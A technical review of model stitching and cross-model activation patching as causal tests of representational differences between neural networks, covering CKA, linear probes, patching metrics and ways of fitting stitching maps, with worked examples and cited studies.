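# Model Stitching and Cross-Model Activation Patching as Causal Tests of Representational Differences

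## Background: representations, decisions and interventions

Model stitching and cross-model activation patching are methods for comparing two neural networks by inserting part of what one computes into the other and observing the output. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other, while cross-model activation patching replaces selected internal states in one network with the states the other computed for the same input. Researchers use these methods to test whether an internal difference between two networks causes a difference in their answers, because measuring the internal difference, however precisely, cannot show this.

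### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by applying a sequence of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. The numbers a layer computes are called its activations, and the full vector of them is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

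Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network with $L$ layers as a composition, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Cutting this chain after layer $i$ gives a lower part $f_{\le i}$ and an upper part $f_{>i}$:

$$f = f_{>i} \circ f_{\le i}, \qquad h_i(x) = f_{\le i}(x), \qquad f(x) = f_{>i}(h_i(x)).$$

The representation of input $x$ at layer $i$ is $h_i(x)$. The layers above $i$ depend on $x$ only through $h_i(x)$. Transplants are possible because, if an experimenter replaces $h_i(x)$ with another vector of the same size, these layers compute an answer from that vector. The readout is the later computation that turns a representation into an answer.

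Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have a particular structure. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe these vectors, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some normalisation steps, layer $i$ performs two additions:

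$$h'_i(x) = h_{i-1}(x) + \mathrm{Attn}_i(h_{i-1}(x)), \qquad h_i(x) = h'_i(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_i(h'_i(x)).$$

The attention module $\mathrm{Attn}_i$ moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron $\mathrm{MLP}_i$ transforms the vector at each position separately. The stream after layer $i$ is the sum of the initial token vectors and everything layers up to $i$ have added.

For a text of $T$ tokens, $h_i(x)$ is an array with $T$ columns, and $h_i^t(x)$ denotes the column at position $t$. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model predicts the next token from the last column, at the position of "in". Any information about the landmark that the model computes at the position of "Tower" must reach that column to affect this prediction, and only attention can move it there. An experimenter can therefore test at which layer and position a piece of information matters.

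### Two models that differ inside and in their answers

A language model might explain how to pick a lock when a user asks, then refuse the same request after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The original model is usually called the base model. An analyst runs both models on the request, records the residual stream after layer 12 in each, and finds that the two sets of vectors differ. The question is whether this difference explains the refusal.

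Pairs like this are of practical interest because, as Barez and colleagues note, many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, among them sycophancy and reward hacking (earning a high training score by means the designers did not intend). But fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout a network, so an analyst who looks for internal differences will nearly always find some. Writing A for the base model and B for the fine-tuned one, the two answers are

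$$f^A(x) = f^A_{>i}(h^A_i(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad f^B(x) = f^B_{>i}(h^B_i(x)).$$

They can differ because the representations differ, because the upper layers differ, or because of both together. $h^A_i(x)$ and $h^B_i(x)$ may also differ only in ways that neither model's upper layers respond to, in which case the difference does not affect the refusal.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone is responsible. But models with dissimilar representations can still give the same outputs. Agreement on one set of inputs is also weak evidence that two models agree in general, because those inputs may have been easy.

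### Measuring representations: CKA and linear probes

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, scores how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. The analyst runs $n$ inputs through both networks and stacks the resulting representations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, then subtracts from every column its mean. Linear CKA, the most common version, is

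$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the dot product of two tables, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, once each has been written out as one long vector. Each table holds the similarity of every input to every other input within one network. CKA is therefore high when the inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, and it reaches 1 when the two tables are proportional. The networks need not have layers of the same width.

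CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, reflected or multiplied by a constant, but changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity, partly because an index that ignored every invertible linear transformation would give all full-rank representations the same score once they had at least as many dimensions as there were inputs. They also point out that the next layer can cancel such a transformation exactly. If $X$ becomes $XA$ and the weights that follow change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, the network's output stays the same, even though the CKA between its old and new representations can be lower than 1.

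A linear probe, by contrast, measures what can be decoded from a single network's representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probing classifier as a function $g$ that maps a layer's representation $h_i(x)$ of an input $x$ to a property $z$ of that input, such as a word's part of speech. In a linear probe, $g$ computes $Wh_i(x) + b$ and picks the label with the highest score. The analyst trains $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples while keeping the network frozen, then measures accuracy on new examples. Restricting the probe to a linear function limits how much it can compute on its own. High accuracy then indicates that the property is linearly decodable at that layer, whereas low accuracy may only mean that the network encodes it nonlinearly.

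A small constructed example shows how poorly both measures can reflect a network's decisions. It uses eight prompts that cover every combination of three yes-or-no properties, each coded as +1 or −1: whether the prompt is in English ($e$), whether it is long ($l$), and whether it asks for something harmful ($m$). Three networks each represent a prompt with two numbers, and all three use the same readout, which outputs a refusal whenever the second number is positive.

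| Network | Representation | Prompts it refuses | Linear CKA with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $(10e,\; m)$ | the harmful ones | 1 |
| Q | $(10l,\; m)$ | the harmful ones | 0.0001 |
| R | $(10e,\; -m)$ | the harmless ones | 1 |

P and Q make the same decision on every prompt, but their CKA is almost zero because the large first coordinate, which the readout does not use, dominates the score. CKA is exactly 1 for P and R, whose representations are reflections of each other, even though they disagree on every prompt. A linear probe on P would recover the prompt's language without error, although language does not affect which prompts P refuses.

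Real networks are less tidy, but the same mismatch can arise in them because neither the formula for CKA nor the definition of a probe includes the upper layers $f_{>i}$. Replacing these layers could change every decision, but both scores at layer $i$ would stay the same. Belinkov points out that researchers train a probe separately from the original network, and that the probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information the probe extracts. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, go further and argue that networks incidentally encode some properties that the task does not require. A later section covers how well CKA predicts the effect of a transplant in practice.

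*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) states this distinction in terms of causal inference. A probe for refusal supports an associational claim, that knowing the representation $h$ helps to predict the output $y$, or $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. The claim that the representation causes the refusal is about $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$, the distribution of outputs when an experimenter sets the representation to $\tilde h$ and runs the rest of the network. The conditional and interventional distributions can differ because of confounding. For example, an earlier layer might detect another feature of the prompt that affects the activations under study and also triggers the refusal by a separate route. A probe would then predict refusals well from activations that do not cause them.

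### Activation patching within one model

With a neural network, unlike most systems that scientists study, an experimenter can carry out the intervention directly. The standard technique is activation patching, which in its ordinary form uses one model and two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. The clean run. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations.
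2. The corrupted run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output.
3. The patched run. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one state, say $h_i^t$, with the value stored from the clean run. All later layers then compute from the altered state.

If the patched run yields "Paris" and the corrupted run did not, the copied state carried something that the model uses to produce "Paris". To grade partial effects, Zhang and Nanda take the difference $D$ between the model's raw scores (logits) for "Paris" and "Rome", and report

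$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it restores the clean answer in full. Repeating the patch over layers and positions gives a map of where the relevant information sits.

The choice of the two prompts determines what such a map can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that patching identifies only the states that process the difference between the prompts. Pairing the English Colosseum prompt with one about the Louvre traces how the model processes the landmark. Pairing it with its Italian translation would trace the language instead, and might miss the components that recall facts because both prompts use them in the same way. The results also hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter tried.

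Within a single model, overwriting the residual stream at every position of a layer with activations from the clean run always reproduces the clean answer, since $f_{>i}(h_i(x_{\text{clean}})) = f(x_{\text{clean}})$. Only partial patches are therefore informative. Patching between two models is informative even when every position is overwritten, because the upper layers that receive the state are not the ones that normally process it.

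### Sufficiency and necessity

In patching experiments, a state is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it produces the behaviour in a run that would otherwise lack it. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the state is removed or replaced with one from a run without the behaviour. The three runs above test sufficiency by copying a clean state into a corrupted run. To test necessity, the experimenter copies a corrupted state into the clean run and checks whether the model still outputs "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure denoising and the second noising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

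They show why with two components, A and B, that jointly determine a third, C. If C needs both, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run destroys the behaviour. A is then necessary but not sufficient. If either one is enough for C, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone has no effect, because B is still intact. A is then sufficient but not necessary. The second case occurs in real transformers, where some attention heads take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, so an ablation with no effect is poor evidence that a network does not use the component.

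Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. A state deep in the network already contains the results of earlier computation, so patching it can restore an answer without showing that the network computed the answer at that layer. A successful patch shows that a component can produce the behaviour, but Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that the component is the mechanism, since other pathways may be equally able to produce it. An average effect over many prompts also does not show what happened on any particular one.

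Both tests also apply to the two models that disagree about the lock. The donor model supplies the state, and the recipient model receives it and produces the output. With the fine-tuned model as donor and the base model as recipient, a refusal would show that the transplanted state is enough to make the base model refuse. With the roles reversed, the experimenter puts the base model's state into the fine-tuned model and checks whether it still refuses.

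## What is transplanted and how the result is scored

To find out why one model explains how to pick a lock and the other refuses, an experimenter must choose how much of the donor model's state to transplant, whether to convert it first, and which change in the recipient's output to measure. Two experiments on the same pair of models can give opposite impressions because they make these choices differently.

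### The stitched model

Let $f$ be the donor and $g$ the recipient. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, cut the donor after layer $i$ and the recipient after layer $j$, and join the two halves with a function $T$, the stitching map:

$$s = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}, \qquad s(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

The donor's lower layers turn the input $x$ into a representation. The map $T$ converts this into a vector of the size that layer $j+1$ of the recipient takes as input, and the recipient's upper layers compute the answer from it. The weights of both networks stay frozen, so training can change only $T$. The two networks may be cut at different depths and may have different architectures.

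The map is usually affine, $T(h) = Wh + b$. In a transformer, Balogh and Jelasity apply the same $W$ and $b$ to the vector at every token position, so the map cannot move information from one position to another. They do the same in convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image.

Papers use different names for the two networks. Balogh and Jelasity call the donor the source and the recipient the receiver. *KLAS* (2026), which stitches networks to improve the trade-off between accuracy and computation, uses nearly the same notation but calls the recipient the target. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) call the donor the bottom model and the recipient the top model.

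### Cross-model activation patching

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, adapted activation patching to two models and a single input, and named the result cross-model activation patching. It takes three runs:

1. The donor run. The donor processes $x$, and the experimenter stores the chosen activations.
2. The baseline run. The recipient processes $x$, and the experimenter records its output.
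3. The patched run. The recipient processes $x$ again, but the experimenter overwrites the chosen activations with those from the donor.

Suppose the experimenter patches the residual stream after layer $i$ at a set of token positions $S$. The upper layers of the recipient then receive

$$\tilde h_i^t(x) = \begin{cases} h_i^{f,t}(x) & \text{if } t \in S,\\ h_i^{g,t}(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

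and the output is $g_{>i}(\tilde h_i(x))$. If $S$ contains every position, $\tilde h_i(x)$ equals $f_{\le i}(x)$ and the output is $g_{>i}(f_{\le i}(x))$. This is the stitched model with both cuts at layer $i$ and no map. The recipient's lower layers still run, but nothing they compute reaches the answer.

The equality holds for a single forward pass. When a model writes a long reply, the experimenter has to repeat the replacement at each new token. Otherwise the recipient's own lower layers compute the states at the new positions, and the donor influences the reply only through the states replaced in the prompt.

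*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies both methods to checkpoints of one language model, saved at successive stages of its training. Stitching without a map shows the depth at which a change in the model's judgments arises, and patching selected positions shows where in the prompt the relevant states are.

### How much to move

Several transplants fall between the full residual stream and a single component, and they differ in how much of the recipient's own computation they preserve. In the table, $h^f_i$ and $h^g_i$ are the donor's and the recipient's residual streams after layer $i$, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto a chosen subspace.

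| What moves | State from which the recipient continues | What the recipient keeps of its own |
|---|---|---|
| All layers below a cut | $h^f_i$ at every position | nothing from layers 1 to $i$ |
| Selected positions | $h^f_i$ at those positions, $h^g_i$ elsewhere | its states at the other positions |
| One layer's contribution | $h^g_{i-1} + (h^f_i - h^f_{i-1})$ | everything that earlier layers added |
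| One component, such as an attention head | $h^g_i$ with that head's output exchanged | all other components |
| A subspace | $h^g_i + \Pi(h^f_i - h^g_i)$ | the part of its state outside the subspace |

The phrase "patching one layer" can refer to the first row or the third. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces a single layer's hidden states in one model with those from its base or fine-tuned counterpart. If the hidden states are the whole residual stream, they include the outputs of earlier layers, so a large effect at layer 12 does not show that the difference arose there.

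Single components have a similar ambiguity, because the output of a donor's attention head depends on both the head's weights and what the donor's earlier layers passed to it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also transplants a component's weights into the recipient, where the component runs on the recipient's own activations. If transplanting a head's activations has an effect but transplanting its weights does not, the head probably collects a signal that other parts of the donor produced.

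In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) patched subspaces of activations from fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B into the base model. The base model correctly answered 36.3% of questions like "What month is four months after June?", while two fine-tuned versions reached 71.9% and 73.3%. Patching the 16 directions along which the models' activations differed most was enough to recover most of this improvement. Both fine-tuned versions also had sharper circular patterns encoding the numbers in such a question, which suggested an explanation for the gain. However, patching the planes that hold the patterns for the starting month and the number of months to add raised the base model's accuracy only to 37.3%, about the same as patching a random subspace of the same size.

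Fine-tuned versions of one base model often use activation space similarly enough that activations can be transplanted between them without a map, but independently trained networks need one. Bansal and colleagues point out that direct transfer fails even between networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. They also reject the opposite extreme, retraining all the recipient's upper layers, because these layers can then learn the task from almost any representation. In their tests, this procedure could fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one.

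The experimenter can also swap the two models' roles. The stitched models $g_{>i} \circ f_{\le i}$ and $f_{>i} \circ g_{\le i}$ share no layers, and one may work even if the other fails.

### The first stitched networks

Stitching began in image recognition. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, wanted to know whether networks with different weights nevertheless capture the same visual information. They called two representations equivalent if some map $E$ converts one into the other for every image:

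$$g_{\le j}(x) \approx E\big(f_{\le i}(x)\big) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Such a map always exists if the donor's representation fully determines the image, because $E$ could reconstruct the image and run the recipient's lower layers on it. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required the map to be simple and used a bank of linear filters.

Their recipient was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge. They replaced its first one to five convolutional layers with those of one of three donor networks of similar design. One donor was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on both. For each combination, they trained the map on ImageNet images with the true labels as the target, then measured how often the stitched network's top prediction was wrong on validation images. Intact AlexNet was wrong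 on 43% of them.

| Last layer taken from the donor | ImageNet donor | Places donor | Donor trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a learned map, the error was above 99%, close to the 99.9% of random guessing. With a learned map, the first layer of every donor worked as well in AlexNet as AlexNet's own first layer. The Places donor's layers became steadily less suitable with depth, and Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images generically while later ones specialise in their training task. Even the worst combination, with 65% error, was far better than chance.

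They define equivalence as matching vectors, but they tested it by measuring classification error. A stitched network can have a low error even if its converted activations are unlike any that the recipient normally computes. The results therefore show that the recipient can use the donor's layers, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

In an extended version of their paper, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) distinguished coverage from equivalence. One representation covers another if a map converts the first into the second, and two representations are equivalent if each covers the other. The distinction mattered when they stitched networks of different designs. Layers from VGG16, a deeper and more accurate classifier, reduced AlexNet's error from 42.5% to 34.9%, while AlexNet's layers nearly always made VGG16 worse. When they put VGG16's layers into ResNet-50, a still more accurate network, every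 combination misclassified more than 90% of images, although VGG16 alone misclassified 28.5% and ResNet-50 alone 24.6%. Lenc and Vedaldi suspected that ResNet-50's residual connections, which VGG16 lacks, caused the failure.

They also stitched layers to themselves, starting the map from random values. The ideal map in this case is the identity, but training did not quite reach it, and the error rose modestly. Imperfect training of the map can therefore cause part of the added error in any stitching experiment.

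### Performing the task and adopting the donor's decisions

In these experiments, a low error meant that the recipient could still classify images into ImageNet categories, not that the stitched network classified them as the donor would have. The Places network was trained to classify scenes and did not produce ImageNet labels, so it had none for AlexNet to reproduce.

The lock-picking example instead tests whether the base model refuses when it receives the fine-tuned model's state. Both models answer the same request, and the experimenter checks which model's answer the transplant produces. The recipient can succeed at the task, adopt the donor's decisions, or do both.

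When the transplant includes a learned map, the training target partly determines which of the two the experimenter will observe. Training minimises the average of some loss $\ell$ between the stitched model's output and a target $t(x)$:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\; t(x)\big)\big].$$

The map's training target can be the true label $y$, the recipient's output $g(x)$ or the donor's output $f(x)$. For example, the recipient might correctly label a photograph of a wolf "wolf" while the donor labels it "husky". Training on true labels or on the recipient's outputs rewards the map for producing "wolf", which removes the donor's mistake. Only training on the donor's outputs rewards "husky". If the recipient had made the mistake instead, training on true labels would reward the donor's answer.

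In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) trained their maps mainly on the recipient's outputs, which they describe as making the stitched network imitate the recipient. They also trained on true labels and found that the results from the two targets correlated very highly. A high correlation is expected when the recipient is usually right, because its outputs then match the true labels on most inputs. But it is weak evidence that the choice of target makes little difference on the disagreement set, the inputs on which donor and recipient give different answers, because at least one of them must be wrong there.

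A map trained on the donor's outputs has the opposite problem. If the stitched model agrees with the donor, the map may have learned to produce the donor's answers from information that the donor did not use for them. Direct matching, which fits the converted activations to the recipient's own, biases the result toward the recipient's decisions. A transplant without a map avoids these biases but is an option only when the two models already share a coordinate system.

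### Measures of the outcome

Two measures compare the stitched model with the intact recipient. Csiszárik and colleagues and Balogh and Jelasity report relative accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues the stitching penalty:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(s)}{\mathrm{acc}(g)}, \qquad \text{stitching penalty} = \mathcal{L}(s) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss or an error rate. The penalty has the same units as $\mathcal{L}$. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage over CKA, because a three-point loss of accuracy is easier to interpret than a fall in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8. Their definition of $s$ uses the best map in the permitted family. Training may not find that map, so the measured penalty is an upper bound, apart from sampling error. At layer 5, Lenc and Vedaldi's Places donor had a penalty of 22 points and a relative accuracy of 35/57, or 0.61. Penalties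 can be negative, as with VGG16's layers in AlexNet (−7.6 points).

Neither formula contains the intact donor's performance. The transfer share does:

$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{m(s) - m(g)}{m(f) - m(g)},$$

where $m$ is any quantity that the experimenter can measure in all three models. Like the score for patching within one model, the share runs from 0, for no effect, to 1, or 100%, when the transplant brings the recipient to the donor's value. For the planes that Todd and colleagues patched, the share of the accuracy gain was about 3%, since accuracy rose by 1 point out of a possible 35.6 or 37.

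A share outside the range from 0 to 100% usually signals that something other than a partial transfer has occurred. VGG16's layers in ResNet-50 are an extreme case. With a donor error of 28.5%, a recipient error of 24.6% and a stitched error above 90%, the share exceeds

$$\frac{90 - 24.6}{28.5 - 24.6} \approx 16.8,$$

or 1,680%. The donor was slightly worse than the recipient, the transplant ruined the recipient, and the formula counts the damage as movement towards the donor. Had the donor been the slightly better network, the same damage would have given a large negative share.

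Working transplants can also produce shares outside the range of 0 to 100%. Suppose one attention head in the donor pushes strongly towards refusal and a later one partly cancels it. Moving only the first can make the recipient more inclined to refuse than the donor, giving a share above 100%. The share can fall below 0 if only the second is moved, because that can push the recipient away from refusal.

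Small gaps between the models can also make the score unstable. Sun and colleagues compute a share for each input and then average the shares, using as $m$ the similarity between an internal state and a direction associated with following instructions. A few inputs on which the two models barely differ can dominate such an average. Dividing the average effect by the average gap is more stable, but it hides variation between inputs.

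The reference point can also be the donor's behaviour. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) joins the first blocks of a donor to the remaining blocks of a 32-block recipient, without a map, and measures how much more of the recipient's characteristic behaviour the hybrid shows than the donor does. This difference falls sharply when the cut moves from after block 8 to after block 16, which suggests that the recipient's blocks 9 to 16 help produce the behaviour.

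Klabunde and colleagues distinguish hard predictions (the single answer a model chooses) from soft ones (its scores or probabilities for all answers), and $m$ can be based on either. *Alignment is Localized* uses a soft measure, the log-probability of a response that human annotators preferred minus that of one they rejected. Soft measures can detect shifts too small to change the model's answer, but a hard measure is needed to show that the answer has changed. Zhang and Nanda found that, in patching within single models, different metrics could lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

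### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Accuracy may reveal little about a model's decisions, as an invented example shows. A donor and a recipient classify the same 1,000 images into many categories. They agree on 900 images and are right on 850 of those. On the other 100, the disagreement set, only the donor is right on 50, only the recipient on 40, and neither on 10. The donor's accuracy is therefore 90.0% and the recipient's 89.0%.

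Two experimenters build stitched models, V and W, from this pair. V keeps the 900 shared answers and gives the donor's answer on 90 of the 100 disagreements, which are spread evenly over the three kinds of case. It is right on 45 of these 90 and on 4 of the 10 where it keeps the recipient's answer. W keeps the recipient's answer on all 100 disagreements but corrects 9 of the mistakes that the donor and recipient share, as a map trained on true labels might.

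| | Recipient | Donor | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 900 agreements | 850 | 850 | 850 | 859 |
| Correct among the 100 disagreements | 40 | 50 | 49 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Disagreements with the donor's answer | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

V and W have the same relative accuracy (1.01) and the same stitching penalty (−0.9 points of error). Their transfer share is also the same, 90%, when $m$ is accuracy. But when $m$ is the fraction of disagreements on which a model gives the donor's answer, the share is 90% for V and 0 for W, which means V has taken on most of the donor's distinctive decisions and W has taken on none.

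To detect this, an experimenter has to separately score the inputs on which the donor and recipient disagree, counting how often the stitched model gives the donor's answer, the recipient's answer or a third one. The experimenter also has to count how often the stitched model gives a new answer on inputs where the two models agree, because that answer cannot have come from either model's decision. In the example, W gives 9 such answers and V gives none.

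The third category matters because a damaged recipient may change its answers without adopting the donor's. When a question allows only "yes" or "no", every changed answer on the disagreement set matches the donor's, so a recipient reduced to guessing would appear to adopt the donor's answer about half the time. Chance matches are rare when a question has many possible answers.

Even frequent matches with the donor run's answer don't prove that the model copied it, because the model might combine the transplanted state with information from its own input and reach the same answer. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) shows this with transplants between two inputs to the same model. In a design where the donor answer and this hybrid answer were the same, the output matched them in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run. In a second design, where the two answers differed, the output matched the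 donor answer in only 12 of 1,994 cases and the hybrid answer in 1,969. These counts use the answer the model actually gave in the donor run, since it can get the donor input wrong. The same precaution applies to transplants between two models, because a transplant that reproduces the donor's mistake has transferred the donor's decision.

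## The learned map between two models

Independently trained networks need a stitching map because they usually use different coordinates, even where they encode the same information. For the same two layers, one way of fitting the map can produce a stitched model nearly as accurate as the recipient, while another produces one that barely works.

### Why separately trained networks need a map

Consider a network with one hidden layer, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the neurons, then

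$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x).$$

The two sides describe networks with different weights and differently ordered activations but identical outputs. A layer of 64 neurons has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, and nothing in training favours any one of them. Transformers have even more freedom. Their modules read the residual stream through one set of weights and write to it through another, so, leaving aside normalisation, rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting these weights to match does not change the output.

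Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of image classifiers that had the same design but different starting weights, without converting the activations passed between them. They then computed the cross-entropy between the stitched model's output and the recipient's own output, which is lower when the two agree. The cross-entropy averaged 6.99 for one design and 4.69 for another. A model that ignored the image and gave each of the ten classes equal probability would score 2.30, so using the unconverted activations was worse than ignoring the image.

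The map must also be simple, because an unrestricted map could classify the image on its own and pass on the result. The experimenter's choice of allowed functions determines which differences between the models the map can remove, and so which differences count as irrelevant in the experiment.

| Class | Form | Differences it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $T(h)=h$ | none |
| Permutation | $T(h)=Ph$ | the order of the neurons |
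| Orthogonal | $T(h)=Qh$ with $Q^{\top}Q=I$ | rotations and reflections, including reordering |
| Affine | $T(h)=Wh+b$ | also shifts, stretching and shearing |
| Low rank | $W$ has rank at most $k$ | as for affine maps, but only $k$ directions get through |
| 1×1 convolution | the same $Wh+b$ at every grid position | affine differences between channels, but not displacement in the image |
| Token-wise linear | the same $W$ (often with a $b$) at every token | linear differences within a token's vector, but not storage at another token |

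The last two rows concern positions rather than the type of matrix, and the maps they describe need far fewer parameters. For a layer with 64 channels on an 8×8 grid, an unrestricted affine map between all 4,096 activations has about 16.8 million parameters, whereas a 1×1 convolution has 4,160. If the two grids differ in size, the experimenter must also resize one.

The class of map matters most when the two models disagree. Networks P and R in the background section share a readout but disagree on every prompt, because P's representation is $(10e, m)$ and R's is $(10e, -m)$. If R is the donor, P is the recipient and the map is the identity, the stitched model makes R's decisions. An orthogonal map can include a reflection that flips the sign of the second number. This turns R's representation into P's, so the stitched model makes P's decision on every prompt. An experimenter who allows reflections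 would conclude that the two representations are equivalent and miss the only difference that affects the decisions.

Permutations alone are too strict for separately trained networks. Csiszárik and colleagues simplified affine maps by penalising large weights and then setting the smallest to zero. When 80 to 90% of the weights were zero, maps fitted to the recipient's activations lost much of their accuracy, so a neuron in one network usually corresponds to a mixture of neurons in the other. Orthogonal maps do better, and in the later layers of these networks they worked as well as unrestricted linear ones. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) uses orthogonal maps to stitch image classifiers, and often finds a suitable one without information about which donor and recipient activations belong to the same image.

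### Direct matching

Direct matching fits the map to the recipient's own activations. The experimenter runs the same $n$ inputs through both models and stacks the activations as the rows of two matrices, $A$ for the donor and $B$ for the recipient. In a convolutional network every grid position contributes a row. The task is to find the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\lVert AM - B\rVert_F,$$

where $M$ is the transpose of $W$ because the activations are now rows. Adding a column of ones to $A$ supplies the shift $b$.

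If $M$ can be any matrix, this is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives $A^{\top}AM = A^{\top}B$, and the solution is

$$M_{\mathrm{LS}} = A^{+}B,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, equal to $(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$ when the columns of $A$ are linearly independent.

Restricting $M$ to orthogonal matrices gives the orthogonal Procrustes problem. An orthogonal $M$ does not change the length of $A$'s rows, so

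$$\lVert AM-B\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^{\top}A^{\top}B),$$

and only the last term depends on $M$. The singular value decomposition $A^{\top}B = USV^{\top}$ writes the matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation or reflection. The trace is largest when $M$ cancels both rotations, which gives $M = UV^{\top}$.

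The best map of rank at most $k$ can also be computed exactly. The experimenter computes the least-squares prediction $AM_{\mathrm{LS}}$, takes its singular value decomposition $USV^{\top}$, and keeps $V_k$, the first $k$ columns of $V$. The resulting map is $M_{\mathrm{LS}}V_kV_k^{\top}$, which keeps only the $k$ directions in which the prediction is largest.

None of these solutions uses labels or the recipient's upper layers, so errors of the same size count equally, whatever their effect on the answer. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) identifies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, as one source of mismatch. If the recipient's value is −3 and the converted value is −1, the squared error is 4 before the ReLU and 0 after it. If the recipient's value is 1 and the converted value is still −1, the squared error is 4 before the ReLU and 1 after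 it. Csiszárik and colleagues tried giving more weight to errors that should matter more. Weights based on the gradient of the recipient's output did not consistently help, but weights that favoured large activations clearly improved the stitched models in one small network.

### Task loss matching

Task loss matching uses the training objective from the previous section, with the true label or the recipient's output as the target. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the recipient's frozen upper layers to the map. Unlike direct matching, this objective uses the output of the upper layers and does not compare the map's output with the recipient's own activations at the cut. Two maps that lead to the same final outputs therefore have the same loss, even if one reproduces those activations and the other produces different activations for every input.

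### How the two methods compared in 2021

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the methods on three convolutional architectures. Tiny-10 is a simple ten-layer network, and ResNet-20 is a deeper one with residual connections. Both classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, with accuracies of 86.6% and 92.0% respectively. The third, Inception V1, predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces. The donor and recipient had the same architecture but different starting weights and a different order of training images.

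Maps trained on the task gave near-perfect relative accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, and their accuracy never collapsed on Tiny-10. Their worst result was 80%, after ResNet-20's first convolution. Least-squares maps did much worse and failed at several layers, although they worked fairly well at nearly all layers of Tiny-10 and in the middle of ResNet-20. Both methods could use any affine map, so the failures came from the criterion for choosing one. A suitable map existed at those layers, but least squares chose a different one because it matched the recipient's activations more closely.

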